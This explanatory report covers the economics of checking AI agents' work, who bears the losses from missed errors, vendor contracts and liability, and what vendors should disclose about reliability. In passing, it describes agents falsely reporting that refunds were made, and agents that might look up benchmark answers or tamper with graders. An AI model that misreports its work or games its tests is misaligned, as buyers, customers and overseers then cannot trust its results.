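A buyer can estimate how many errors the software misses only if someone checks a random sample of the work it passed, as well as the work it flagged.

Suppose the software reviews 1,000 refunds, flags 100 and passes 900. Staff check the flagged refunds and find 80 real errors. They then check 100 of the passed refunds, chosen at random, and find two more. If that 2% error rate holds for all 900 passed refunds, the software missed about 18 errors and caught 80 out of 98, or about 82%.

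That estimate is rough. With 95% confidence, the software could have missed anywhere from two to about 60 errors, so it may have caught as few as 56% of all errors or as many as 98%. If staff checked 400 passed refunds and found eight errors, the estimate would still be 82%, but the range would narrow to about 72% to 89%.

The sample has to be random because people who pick out suspicious-looking refunds tend to look for faults they already know. Random checks can also turn up kinds of error nobody expected, and staff can then write fixed rules to catch them. Adding a few refunds with known errors to the sample would test whether the checkers are still paying attention.

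Spot checks are bad at finding rare disasters. If one refund in 10,000 empties the shop's account, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. When someone can describe such a fault in advance, a rule that checks every refund before payment protects the shop much better.

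## Who pays for checking, and for the errors it misses?

Whoever receives an agent's output tends to spend the time checking it and bear the losses from errors the check misses. Inside a company, that is the reviewer or the next colleague in line, but it can also be a volunteer, a court or a customer outside the company. Vendors' contracts leave most of the remaining risk with the buyer. Courts and regulators have begun to prevent buyers from passing that risk on to customers, but they have done less to move it back to vendors.

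### The reviewing worker

The worker who decides how carefully to check an agent's output usually bears only part of the loss from a missed error. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, the worker and the institution both gain when a task succeeds and lose when it fails, but the institution has more at stake and the worker bears more of the effort of checking. The worker's best amount of checking can therefore be too little for the institution, even if the worker is diligent and judges the AI correctly.

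The bookkeeper from the earlier example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a missed error wastes 1,200 minutes of work, but only 150 of those minutes are the bookkeeper's own and the rest belong to other staff. With an agent that is right 70% of the time and the same formula for diminishing returns as before, the best check for each side is:

| | Best for the bookkeeper | Best for the shop |
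|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each check | 9 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Errors caught | 76% | 98% |
| Bookkeeper's time per statement | 34 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Total cost to the shop per statement | 112 minutes | 52 minutes |

Working by hand takes 60 minutes. The bookkeeper saves 26 minutes by using the agent with a short check, but the shop ends up 52 minutes worse off than if it had never bought the agent.

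A better agent may not help the people who rely on the statements. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the mathematics of search to show that a worker who checks optimally lets errors through at the same rate however good the AI is, until the AI is good enough not to need checking. If the bookkeeper's agent improved from 70% to 90% accuracy, the best checking time for the bookkeeper would fall from nine minutes to two, but about 72 in every 1,000 statements would still go out wrong.

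The same paper calculates the time lost by trusting an AI too much. If κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error, and the worker thinks errors are m times rarer than they are, the whole workflow loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per task. With κ at 10 minutes and m at 3, the worker spends 11 minutes less on checking, but the extra missed errors waste 20 minutes elsewhere, for a net loss of nine. A manager who timed only the worker would see the 11 minutes saved but not the 20 lost. In this model, a worker who judges the AI correctly but bears only a third of the loss from each missed error would check just as little and cause the same net loss.

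Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. A diagnosis counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with the AI's help, which cut the time taken by about a third. The AI alone got 14 right. A difference of two patients could easily be due to chance, and the researchers use the data to show how to fit their model rather than to test it. Employers should still worry about this pattern, because the extra errors are harder to see than the time saved.

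In the model, a better AI can even leave the institution worse off, because people who are poor at checking stop doing the job themselves and pass on the AI's answers. Huang and colleagues consider two changes to workers' incentives. The first gives every worker the same larger share of the benefit from success, which has uneven effects because workers differ in how well they check. The second rewards checking itself, which leads more workers to check what they delegate, but only if the employer can observe the checking. Planting known errors in the work, as the last section suggested, is a better way to do this than timing how long workers spend on a page, which is a poor measure of attention.

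### Colleagues who receive the output

A check that one worker skips often becomes a colleague's job. In an anonymous survey at the software company JetBrains, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*). This took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than other staff to have handled such material (73% compared with 50%) but reported no more benefit from AI.

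Technical staff who used coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours a week, much more than the 1.6 hours lost. Both figures are the respondents' own estimates. The question about savings covered only the respondent's own tool, so a sender could report saving 10 hours without subtracting any time recipients lost. The respondents were volunteers at a company that makes AI coding tools.

The best-known figure for this cost is probably too high. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't move the task forward. Fortune (2025) reported that 40% had received some in the past month, that each piece took them almost two hours to deal with, and that this could cost a company with 10,000 workers more than $9 million a year. However, one of the researchers told AB Magazine's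 *Stop the workslop* that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. The published cost of $186 a month per affected employee seems to count the full two hours. If so, the part due to AI is closer to $30.

Recipients also resent having to do the checking. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream instead of removing it. One complained about colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to verify it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Some said they would be wary of anything the same colleague sent later, which means more checking even when the next document is sound.

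A company can encourage workers to leave checking to others by rewarding only the output they send. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a firm told its developers to double their output and measured progress by the number of code changes merged per engineer. As the load on each reviewer grew, the share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The firm's target measured none of these effects. For the same reason, *Queue & AI* (2026) warns that productivity statistics can overstate what an organisation gains from AI when rework has only moved to someone else.

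### Maintainers and courts

Open-source maintainers, who are often unpaid, receive code from strangers and cannot make those strangers' employers send less. After the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became available, projects received more contributions, but their core members, the most experienced developers, reviewed 6.5% more code and contributed 19% less of their own, according to *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025).

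Even good AI output can be a burden on the people who check it. In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg said security reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". Users of curl benefit when someone finds a real flaw, but a small team has to investigate every report, and Stenberg described working longer hours than ever. Filtering out bad reports would not solve this, because most of the work now comes from credible ones.

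Some maintainers respond by asking senders to do more of the work first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Most did not reject AI-written changes outright, but they wanted a clear reason for the change, a limited scope, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. The reviewer has to supply whatever is missing, and the researchers call this missing work "reviewability debt".

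Some open-source projects now have rules on AI use. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 78% allowed AI help, 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required disclosure. Stricter treatment also hurts honest newcomers. Rahman and colleagues also cite Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that projects accepted 18% fewer changes from one-time contributors than they otherwise would have. Some of those changes may have been worse, but some newcomers were probably turned away because of other people's careless submissions.

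Courts have more power than maintainers, because they know who signed a document and can make that person pay. In the California case *Lacey v. State Farm*, a court-appointed official found in May 2025 that about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong and that at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Lawyers had used AI to prepare the material. The official ordered the two law firms responsible to pay about $31,000 towards the costs of the proceedings. The firms that should have checked the citations therefore had to pay, but only after someone else had noticed the errors.

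### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Scientific publishing shows what can happen when submitting work becomes easier but checking it does not. On arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, volunteer moderators check that each submission is a genuine research paper but don't review it in depth. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a calendar month, with no more than three in progress at once. Boboris (2026) announced the rule and gave the figures behind it in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

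| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv doubled over eight years, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

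*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) explains why the old system for filtering papers stopped working. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of effort, which discouraged most people with nothing to report before anyone had to review their work. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers correspondingly easier to check.

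Senders then send too much. Suppose, for example, that a researcher values having a paper on arXiv as much as 100 hours of work. A strong paper has a 90% chance of acceptance and a thin one 10%, so sending the strong paper is worth 90 hours on average and sending the thin one is worth 10. If either takes 50 hours to write, only the strong paper is worth the effort, but if AI cuts the writing to five hours, the thin one is too.

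Now suppose that each submission also takes six hours of other people's time, counting the moderators' work and the delay to everyone else in the queue. The thin paper then takes 11 hours in total for an expected gain of 10, so it would be better if nobody sent it. The researcher sends it anyway, because only five of the 11 hours are the researcher's own. Even someone acting in good faith will make the same choice if they ignore the time strangers lose.

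A fee worth six hours' work would deter the thin paper and leave the strong one well worth submitting, but it would be hardest on researchers without funding. arXiv's limit allows each researcher two submissions a month, so someone with two strong papers would be foolish to submit a thin one instead. The limit has much less effect on a researcher with nothing better to send, who can still submit two thin papers every month.

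arXiv submissions kept rising after the limit took effect and reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If arXiv applied the rule without exceptions, those papers came from at least 21,076 submitters, so a few prolific people cannot account for most of the volume. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that members of a large team can get around the rule by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. One month's total does not show that the limit failed, since submissions might have risen faster without it.

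Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the spare time of volunteers. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and the rule restricts productive researchers in the same way as spammers. That is a serious drawback, and arXiv itself calls the rule a stopgap. Avasthi also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit of two, but this part of the rule is easier to defend because it gives researchers a reason to check a paper before a moderator has to.

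arXiv also punishes careless senders. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist or leftover instructions from the model, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. The required standard is "incontrovertible evidence", which protects the innocent but reaches only people who leave obvious traces. A thin paper with real references would pass.

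Ma proposes making papers easier to check instead. Each reader who wants to verify a paper has to work out for themselves which evidence supports which claim. Ma wants authors to publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. If that took the author five extra hours and saved 20 readers half an hour each, readers would save ten hours in total. Ahuja's financial models similarly included a source for each answer. Ma has built only a prototype, though, and an AI could produce a plausible-looking blueprint for a bad paper.

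Moderators and reviewers can also pass the work of checking back to the people who submit to them. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. An author who receives such a review has to check whether its criticisms are real, and that work does not itself improve the paper.

### What contracts leave with the buyer

A buyer knows who sold it the agent and can agree in advance on who will pay for errors. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that whether responsibility can move from one organisation to another depends on how much it costs to tell whether the output is right, and on whether contracts, professional rules and daily practice allow someone else to answer for it. A firm can buy the extraction of invoice numbers from a vendor like any other component, because errors are cheap to find and the vendor can accept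 responsibility for them. An auditor, however, still has to defend the result they sign, even though the vendor's software may do most of the work behind it.

Most standard contracts leave responsibility with the buyer even when it could be assigned to someone else. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic made customers responsible for deciding whether output was suitable for its purpose and when a person should review it. Anthropic also told customers not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Google warned in its cloud terms that output might be inaccurate. OpenAI and Anthropic also limited most of their liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous year.

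All three companies did promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims over the output, which shows that vendors will accept a risk when they have to. Fear of copyright problems was driving customers away, and those problems often start with the training data, which only the developer controls. Losses from wrong answers depend much more on how the buyer uses the answers, so a vendor would find these losses harder to price.

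Suppose the shop pays $6,000 a year for its refund agent, and the agent issues $40,000 in refunds it should have refused. Under such a limit, the shop could recover at most $6,000. It would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and the vendor made none about accuracy in the contract. Large buyers can negotiate better terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept the standard ones.

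A better contract would help only a buyer who can prove what went wrong. Companies used to keep rules such as refund limits in software with an owner, a version history and a record of tests. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that these rules are now often in instructions that somebody typed into an agent. They call the result "rule debt". If the shop cannot establish which instructions its agent had on the day of a wrong refund, it will struggle to show that the vendor was at fault.

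### Paying only for results

A vendor's pricing also affects who pays for failures. Many vendors charge by use, often by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. The buyer then pays for both failed and successful attempts, and the failures can cost more. Agarwal and colleagues cite tests in which agents used more tokens when they failed, because they kept rereading files and retrying. The total cost is also hard to predict. Among weeks in which JetBrains engineers produced similar numbers of code changes, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th.

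Under outcome pricing, the buyer pays only when the agent succeeds. The vendor bears the cost of running the agent on tasks that fail, so the vendor has a direct reason to improve the agent or hand difficult cases to staff early. The vendor may also be better able than the buyer to absorb the risk, because good and bad months average out over thousands of customers.

Who pays for failures then depends largely on who defines success. Intercom charges for a conversation if the customer leaves without asking for more help. In the earlier example, 700 of the 1,000 requests to a shop's agent were counted as resolved, although 150 of those customers had given up. At $1 per resolution, the shop would pay $700, including $150 for failures, so each of the 550 solved problems would cost it about $1.27. This definition also rewards the vendor for making a human hard to reach, since the vendor earns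 $1 when a customer gives up but nothing when the customer gets through to staff. Salesforce's promise not to charge when a customer asks for a person or leaves unhappy should remove some of that incentive.

Outcome pricing also puts only the vendor's fee at risk. For example, an agent might falsely tell 50 customers a month that it has refunded them $54 each. If the shop discovers all 50 errors, the vendor returns $50 in fees, while the shop owes customers $2,700 that it may already have recorded as paid, and has to deal with their complaints. If nobody discovers them, the vendor keeps the $50. The shop could ask for a larger credit, such as ten times the fee, for each false report of success. This would give the vendor a much stronger reason to prevent the errors, though the shop would have to check a random sample to claim the credits.

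### When an error reaches a customer

A contract between a vendor and a shop does not bind Mei Davis, who did not sign it. Davis's claim is against the shop. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was an early test of such a claim. The airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt, the customer, should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

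The small-claims tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But other courts are likely to find its reasoning persuasive, and the British regulator's view that a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee leads to the same result. Moffatt still had to notice the error, collect evidence and bring a claim. Many customers would not do that for C$650, and fewer would for the price of a water bottle, so a business can be fully liable in law but pay for only a few of its agent's mistakes.

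Developers have had more success in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. A warning can help chatbot users who are able to check the answer. It helps less when an agent acts before anyone reads its output, and it doesn't help third parties who never saw it.

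Vendors can sometimes be sued over decisions their software helps make. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the vendor of software that employers used to screen candidates, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the discrimination claims go ahead. The judge reasoned that employers had handed part of their hiring decisions to Workday, which could make the company their agent in the legal sense. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. A similar argument might apply to other vendors whose products make decisions for the buyer, but it relies on employment law and would not easily extend to a wrong refund.

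The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive puts more of the cost on developers. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one.

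However, the directive covers few of the errors that office agents make. Companies cannot claim under it, and people can claim only for injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes purely financial losses, and property and data used only for work. If an agent wiped Davis's family photographs, Davis might have a claim against the developer. The directive would not help Davis recover a missing $54.04, or help the shop recover $40,000 in wrong refunds.

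The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That could give an outsider a claim against the developer as well as the business that used the agent. Much would depend on what "unintended" means, since the word could cover both an agent that misreads a refund policy and one that correctly follows a policy the shop wrote badly.

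### What insurers will cover

A buyer can also pay an insurer to take some of the risk, but ordinary business policies may not cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. A shop whose policy has no wording on AI may be covered today but lose that cover at its next renewal.

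Insurers have good reason to worry about AI agents. They can afford claims that arrive separately, such as claims for house fires in different towns. But thousands of businesses may run agents on the same model, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

Some specialist insurers do sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. For this kind of policy, the insurer and the buyer need to agree on a measurement of the agent's reliability before the cover starts. The buyer also still bears the cost of the expected errors. If the agent was right 95% of the time at the start and still is, the policy would not pay for the other 5%, even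 if one of those errors led to a claim like Moffatt's.

Insurance spreads the cost of errors but doesn't remove it, because premiums have to cover the expected claims. It can reduce errors if the insurer charges less for agents that test well, or requires a limit on the payments an agent can make unsupervised. An insurer that handles claims from many buyers may also notice a recurring fault before any single buyer does.

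### Should vendors or buyers pay?

The strongest reason to make vendors pay is that they can fix a fault once for everyone. Suppose an agent mishandles purchases split between two cards, costing each of 500 shops $200 a year, and the vendor could correct the fault for $20,000. The repair would save the shops $100,000 a year in total. No shop would pay for it alone, and a $200 loss hardly justifies auditing the agent. If the vendor had to cover the shops' losses, it would make the repair at once. The vendor also has test results, reports from other customers and knowledge of the next model update, none of which the shops can see.

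The risk of losing customers already gives vendors a reason to fix errors that buyers notice, but a much weaker reason to fix false reports of success, which buyers are less likely to notice.

Buyers, however, decide what the agent does. The same agent may be adequate for refunding water bottles but too risky for running a payroll, and its vendor may not know which job it has. A shop knows what its products cost, so it can set a $100 limit on refunds made without approval in a few minutes. Buyers also write the policies the agent follows. When an airline's rules are unclear about whether a passenger may upgrade and then change a flight, as in the benchmark described earlier, it would be odd to charge the vendor for the agent's choice.

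Making vendors pay for every error would also weaken the buyer's reason to check, because the buyer, like the bookkeeper, would not bear the loss. Vendors would raise prices to cover the errors that careless customers miss, and might refuse to serve hospitals or small firms. Making buyers pay for every error, as the standard contracts of 2025 came close to doing, weakens the vendor's reason to prevent them.

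A better division would make each party pay for the errors it can control. The vendor would pay for faults that recur across customers in uses it has advertised, and for an agent's false reports that a task is done. The buyer would pay when it used the agent for something else, gave it unclear rules or skipped a check it had agreed to make. An injured customer would claim from the buyer, the only party the customer dealt with, and the buyer could then recover the vendor's share. People outside the sale, such as maintainers and moderators, have no contract to rely on, so they need the power to refuse, limit or charge for agents' submissions.

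This would be harder to run than a simple rule because it requires a record of the agent's instructions, the model version and every action it took, and the two sides would still argue about borderline cases. For a $54 refund, the argument would cost more than the error. Paying a fixed credit for each proven failure would cost less than settling disputes individually, and detailed investigation would make sense only for large losses.

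## What should vendors disclose about reliability?

A vendor that advertises a success rate should publish enough about the test for a buyer to estimate how many errors the agent will make in the buyer's own work, how serious they will be, and how much checking it will take to find them. No law requires this for an ordinary office agent, and the voluntary guidance covers only part of it.

### The facts behind a success rate

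A success rate depends on the tasks, so the vendor should explain where they came from and how closely they resemble the work it is selling the agent to do. The rate also depends on the version of the test. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 33.8% on the harder version 3.0. Terminal-Bench lists the model and harness beside each score. A vendor should do the same and add the effort setting and the date, because a change in any of these can change the result.

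The vendor should also report the number of different tasks, the number of runs per task, and both pass@1 and pass^k with their margins of error. Pass@1 gives the expected number of errors, and pass^k shows the share of the work the agent gets right every time. AI 800-3, a February 2026 report on statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. A buyer needs an estimate of the second, which is less certain.

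The grader's error rate lets a buyer correct the score. Suppose the grader wrongly fails a share f of good runs and wrongly passes a share g of bad ones. If the agent's true success rate is p, then:

reported rate = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g

p = (reported rate − g) ÷ (1 − f − g)

If a grader never fails good work but passes 30% of bad work, a reported success rate of 95% means a true rate of about 93%, or 71 errors in 1,000 tasks instead of 50. Vendors can find both of the grader's error rates by having people grade some of the same runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

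Discrimination shows whether the agent's stated confidence can help staff find its errors. The review burden shows how much staff will have to read to keep errors within a stated limit. Buyers also need to know how severe the failures were, because an average counts a refund that arrives a day late the same as one sent to a stranger's card.

Human help can make an agent look more independent than it is. The vendor should report how often someone answered the agent's questions, corrected it or chose its best attempt during the test. It should also report how many tasks the agent passed to staff, because an agent that handed off the harder half of its tasks might score 99% on the rest.

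Cost per accepted result is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of results a buyer would accept. Agents with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Fable 5 scored 33.8%, but Sol cost about 40% less to run.

Finally, buyers should know who ran the test and who paid for it, because either may have wanted a particular result. Terminal-Bench lists its sponsors, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from these two companies took the top two places in the first results for version 3.0, though this does not prove bias.

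### Two invented refund agents

Suppose two vendors each offer the shop a refund agent (the agents and all figures below are invented). One vendor advertises Agent X at 95% accuracy and 50 cents per refund, and the other advertises Agent Y at 92% and 80 cents. X looks both better and cheaper until the shop sees the full disclosures.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 400 past requests from ten shops, 8% of them for purchases split between two cards | Same |
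| Model and harness | October 2026 model, vendor's harness | September 2026 model, vendor's harness |
| Runs | 5 per task, 2,000 in total | Same |
| Pass@1 | 95%, ± 1 point | 92%, ± 2.5 points |
| Pass^5 | 80%, ± 4 points | 90%, ± 3 points |
| Grader | Comparison with the correct records; people disagreed with 1 verdict in 200 | Same |
| Discrimination | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Severe failures | 10 in 1,000 refunds go to the wrong card | 1 in 1,000 |
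| Human help | None | None |
| Fee per accepted refund | $0.53 | $0.87 |
| Review burden, with at most 10 errors left in 1,000 | 75% | 8% |
| Tester and funding | Independent laboratory, paid by the vendor | Same |

The shop handles 1,000 refunds a month and will tolerate at most ten errors. Each check costs $2 in staff time, and redoing a refund costs $5. Assume staff notice every error in the refunds they check.

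| Monthly cost | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $500 | $800 |
| Checks | $1,500 | $160 |
| Redoing the errors found | $200 | $360 |
| Total | $2,200 | $1,320 |

Agent Y makes 80 errors a month, but 72 of them are on the 80 split-card purchases, and it reports low confidence on every one of these purchases. Staff who check them find 72 errors, leaving eight undetected. Agent X makes only 50 errors, but they are scattered and its confidence scores are little better than chance, so staff must check 750 refunds to find 40 of them. With Y, the shop could save even more by sending split-card purchases straight to staff, which would reduce the total to $1,136.

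If the errors that remain after review are a typical mix, X would send about two refunds a month to the wrong card, and Y would send about one every ten months.

A shop that could tolerate 50 errors a month might reasonably choose X instead. It would not need to check X's work and would pay only $500, compared with about $1,020 for Y, but ten of X's errors would be payments to the wrong card. Vendors should therefore publish the review burden at several error limits.

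Agent Y's discrimination score is far better than those of most real models on the Princeton group's airline tasks. To reach 0.95, a vendor would probably have to add fixed rules that lower the agent's confidence on requests it is known to handle badly.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule on disclosing accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to declare its levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to include the accuracy found in testing, the accuracy buyers can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that might affect that accuracy. If handling refunds counted as high-risk, the vendor of Agent Y would presumably have to mention split-card purchases.

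The National Law Review's examples of high-risk uses are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Refunds are not on the list, so the accuracy rules would cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that refunds water bottles.

The EU has also postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act sets no minimum figure and does not mention repeated runs, so a vendor could apparently declare an average success rate and leave out pass^k. High-risk systems must "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle, which a regulator might treat as a reason to ask for repeated runs, but the phrase may mean only that accuracy must not decline over time. The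 Act also directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, which could eventually produce a common method.

In the United States, the FTC can pursue a vendor that makes a deceptive claim, but it does not require agent vendors to publish a standard set of results. A vendor can therefore avoid defending a success rate by not advertising one.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

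The main American guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guide is for people who test language models and agents, but NIST also expects it to help organisations that use test results when buying AI. As Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST asks testers to state what they are measuring, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. NIST also warns that a model with internet access may be able to look up the answers.

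Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Rabanser and colleagues, welcomes the draft but objects that it concentrates on capability. NIST treats the number of runs per task as a tradeoff between cost and certainty, but the group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. It also asks for tests with reworded requests, measurements of stated confidence, and reports of the worst failures as well as the average. It wants vendors to say whether a person will review the agent's output, because an unattended agent needs a higher success rate.

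The group also supports NIST's suggestion that testers release transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. It analysed transcripts of its own customer-service tests and found the wrong charges and refunds, which success rates alone would not have shown.

If Agent Y's laboratory can afford 2,000 runs, it could run 2,000 different tasks once each and estimate the average to within about 1.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for 400 tasks run five times each. But it could not then calculate pass^5 or tell which tasks fail only sometimes. A sensible compromise would be to run many tasks once and repeat a random sample of them. However, writing 1,600 more tasks would cost much more than running them, so for most vendors repeated runs are the cheaper way to learn more.

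NIST's work specifically on agents has concentrated on security. In January, it asked for evidence through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February, it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers security, identity and how agents work with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

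Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that unreliability is a security problem even when nobody is attacking the agent. An agent that treats identical refund requests differently is not enforcing the company's rules. The Princeton group recommends minimum reliability scores that depend on how a company will use the agent, with stricter requirements for one that handles money than for an internal research assistant. The group also recommends that NIST develop standard test procedures so that buyers can compare agents. The group has an interest in this advice, since it recommends its own metrics, but a buyer could follow most of the advice without adopting all twelve metrics.

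International guidance has a similar gap. The International Network's advice, published in July 2026, does not cover tests of agents. It refers readers to NIST's draft and the Princeton research, among other sources. At the Seoul meeting that accompanied the publication, members were still discussing how to evaluate agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

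A newer NIST project may eventually be more useful to buyers. NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses for AI, and uplift is how much better people can perform with AI than without it. A buyer choosing an assistant would learn more from that comparison than from the success rate of the agent alone.

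### What developers and benchmarks already publish

Developers of leading models usually publish a system card, a long report on a new model's tests and risks. Since January 2026, California has required developers to report on new frontier models, but the reports mainly have to cover intended uses and catastrophic risks. The rest is largely up to the developer, so OpenAI could leave out the size of Astra's hallucination test. A system card is also about a model, so if another vendor puts that model in its own harness and sells it as a refund agent, the buyer needs a separate test of the whole product.

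There is little public information about finished agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey published in February 2026, examined 30 agents and found that 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had none from outside testers. The survey concentrated on safety, so it does not show how many vendors publish pass^k or a review burden. It also predates most of the agents now on sale.

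Some benchmarks already provide much of what a buyer needs. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes a set of 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping, released in May 2026 to test whether memory of earlier work makes agents more useful. Testers run each task five times and report the average success rate, pass^5, the average cost per task, and a score from one to five for how well the agent treated the customer, including whether it asked for confirmation before acting.

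Microsoft's baseline shows why the extra figures matter. GPT-5.1 without memory reliably completed fewer than half of the tasks, and it succeeded on all five runs for only about 30% of travel tasks. The simulated customers push back and withhold details until the agent asks, but Microsoft found that they accounted for only about 1% of the variation in results, so the agent is the more likely cause of the inconsistency.

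The STATE-Bench announcement includes no measure of discrimination, severity or review burden, and no error rate for the AI judge, which grades conversation quality and tasks that don't change a record. A vendor could add these measures without writing new tasks. But STATE-Bench is voluntary, and a vendor with a poor pass^5 can publish a score from another benchmark instead.

### Checking what vendors disclose

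Independent testing helps only if the vendor cannot choose which results to publish. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 92%, and its vendor pays for five tests of 50 tasks each. On average, the best score will be about 96%. If the vendor advertises only that score, it will mislead buyers even if the laboratory ran every test correctly. To prevent this, the vendor could register the tasks, number of runs and model version with the laboratory before each test, and the laboratory could publish every result.

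Keeping the tasks private prevents the model from learning the answers in advance. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation, which launched in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Participation is voluntary, and the programme doesn't yet help buyers of agents because it will begin with models that interpret both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

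Private tests make it harder for outsiders to find broken tasks, which have been common even in public benchmarks. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) points out that private methods, code and data are harder to scrutinise. A laboratory could publish its method and sample tasks, let an outside auditor inspect the rest, and release old tasks when it replaces them.

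Terminal-Bench is more open, giving agents internet access but telling them not to look for solutions. It reports that this instruction was "surprisingly effective". The grader runs separately from the agent, so the agent has fewer ways to tamper with it. This setup seems reasonable for a public benchmark, but a buyer making an expensive purchase should not have to rely on results that depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

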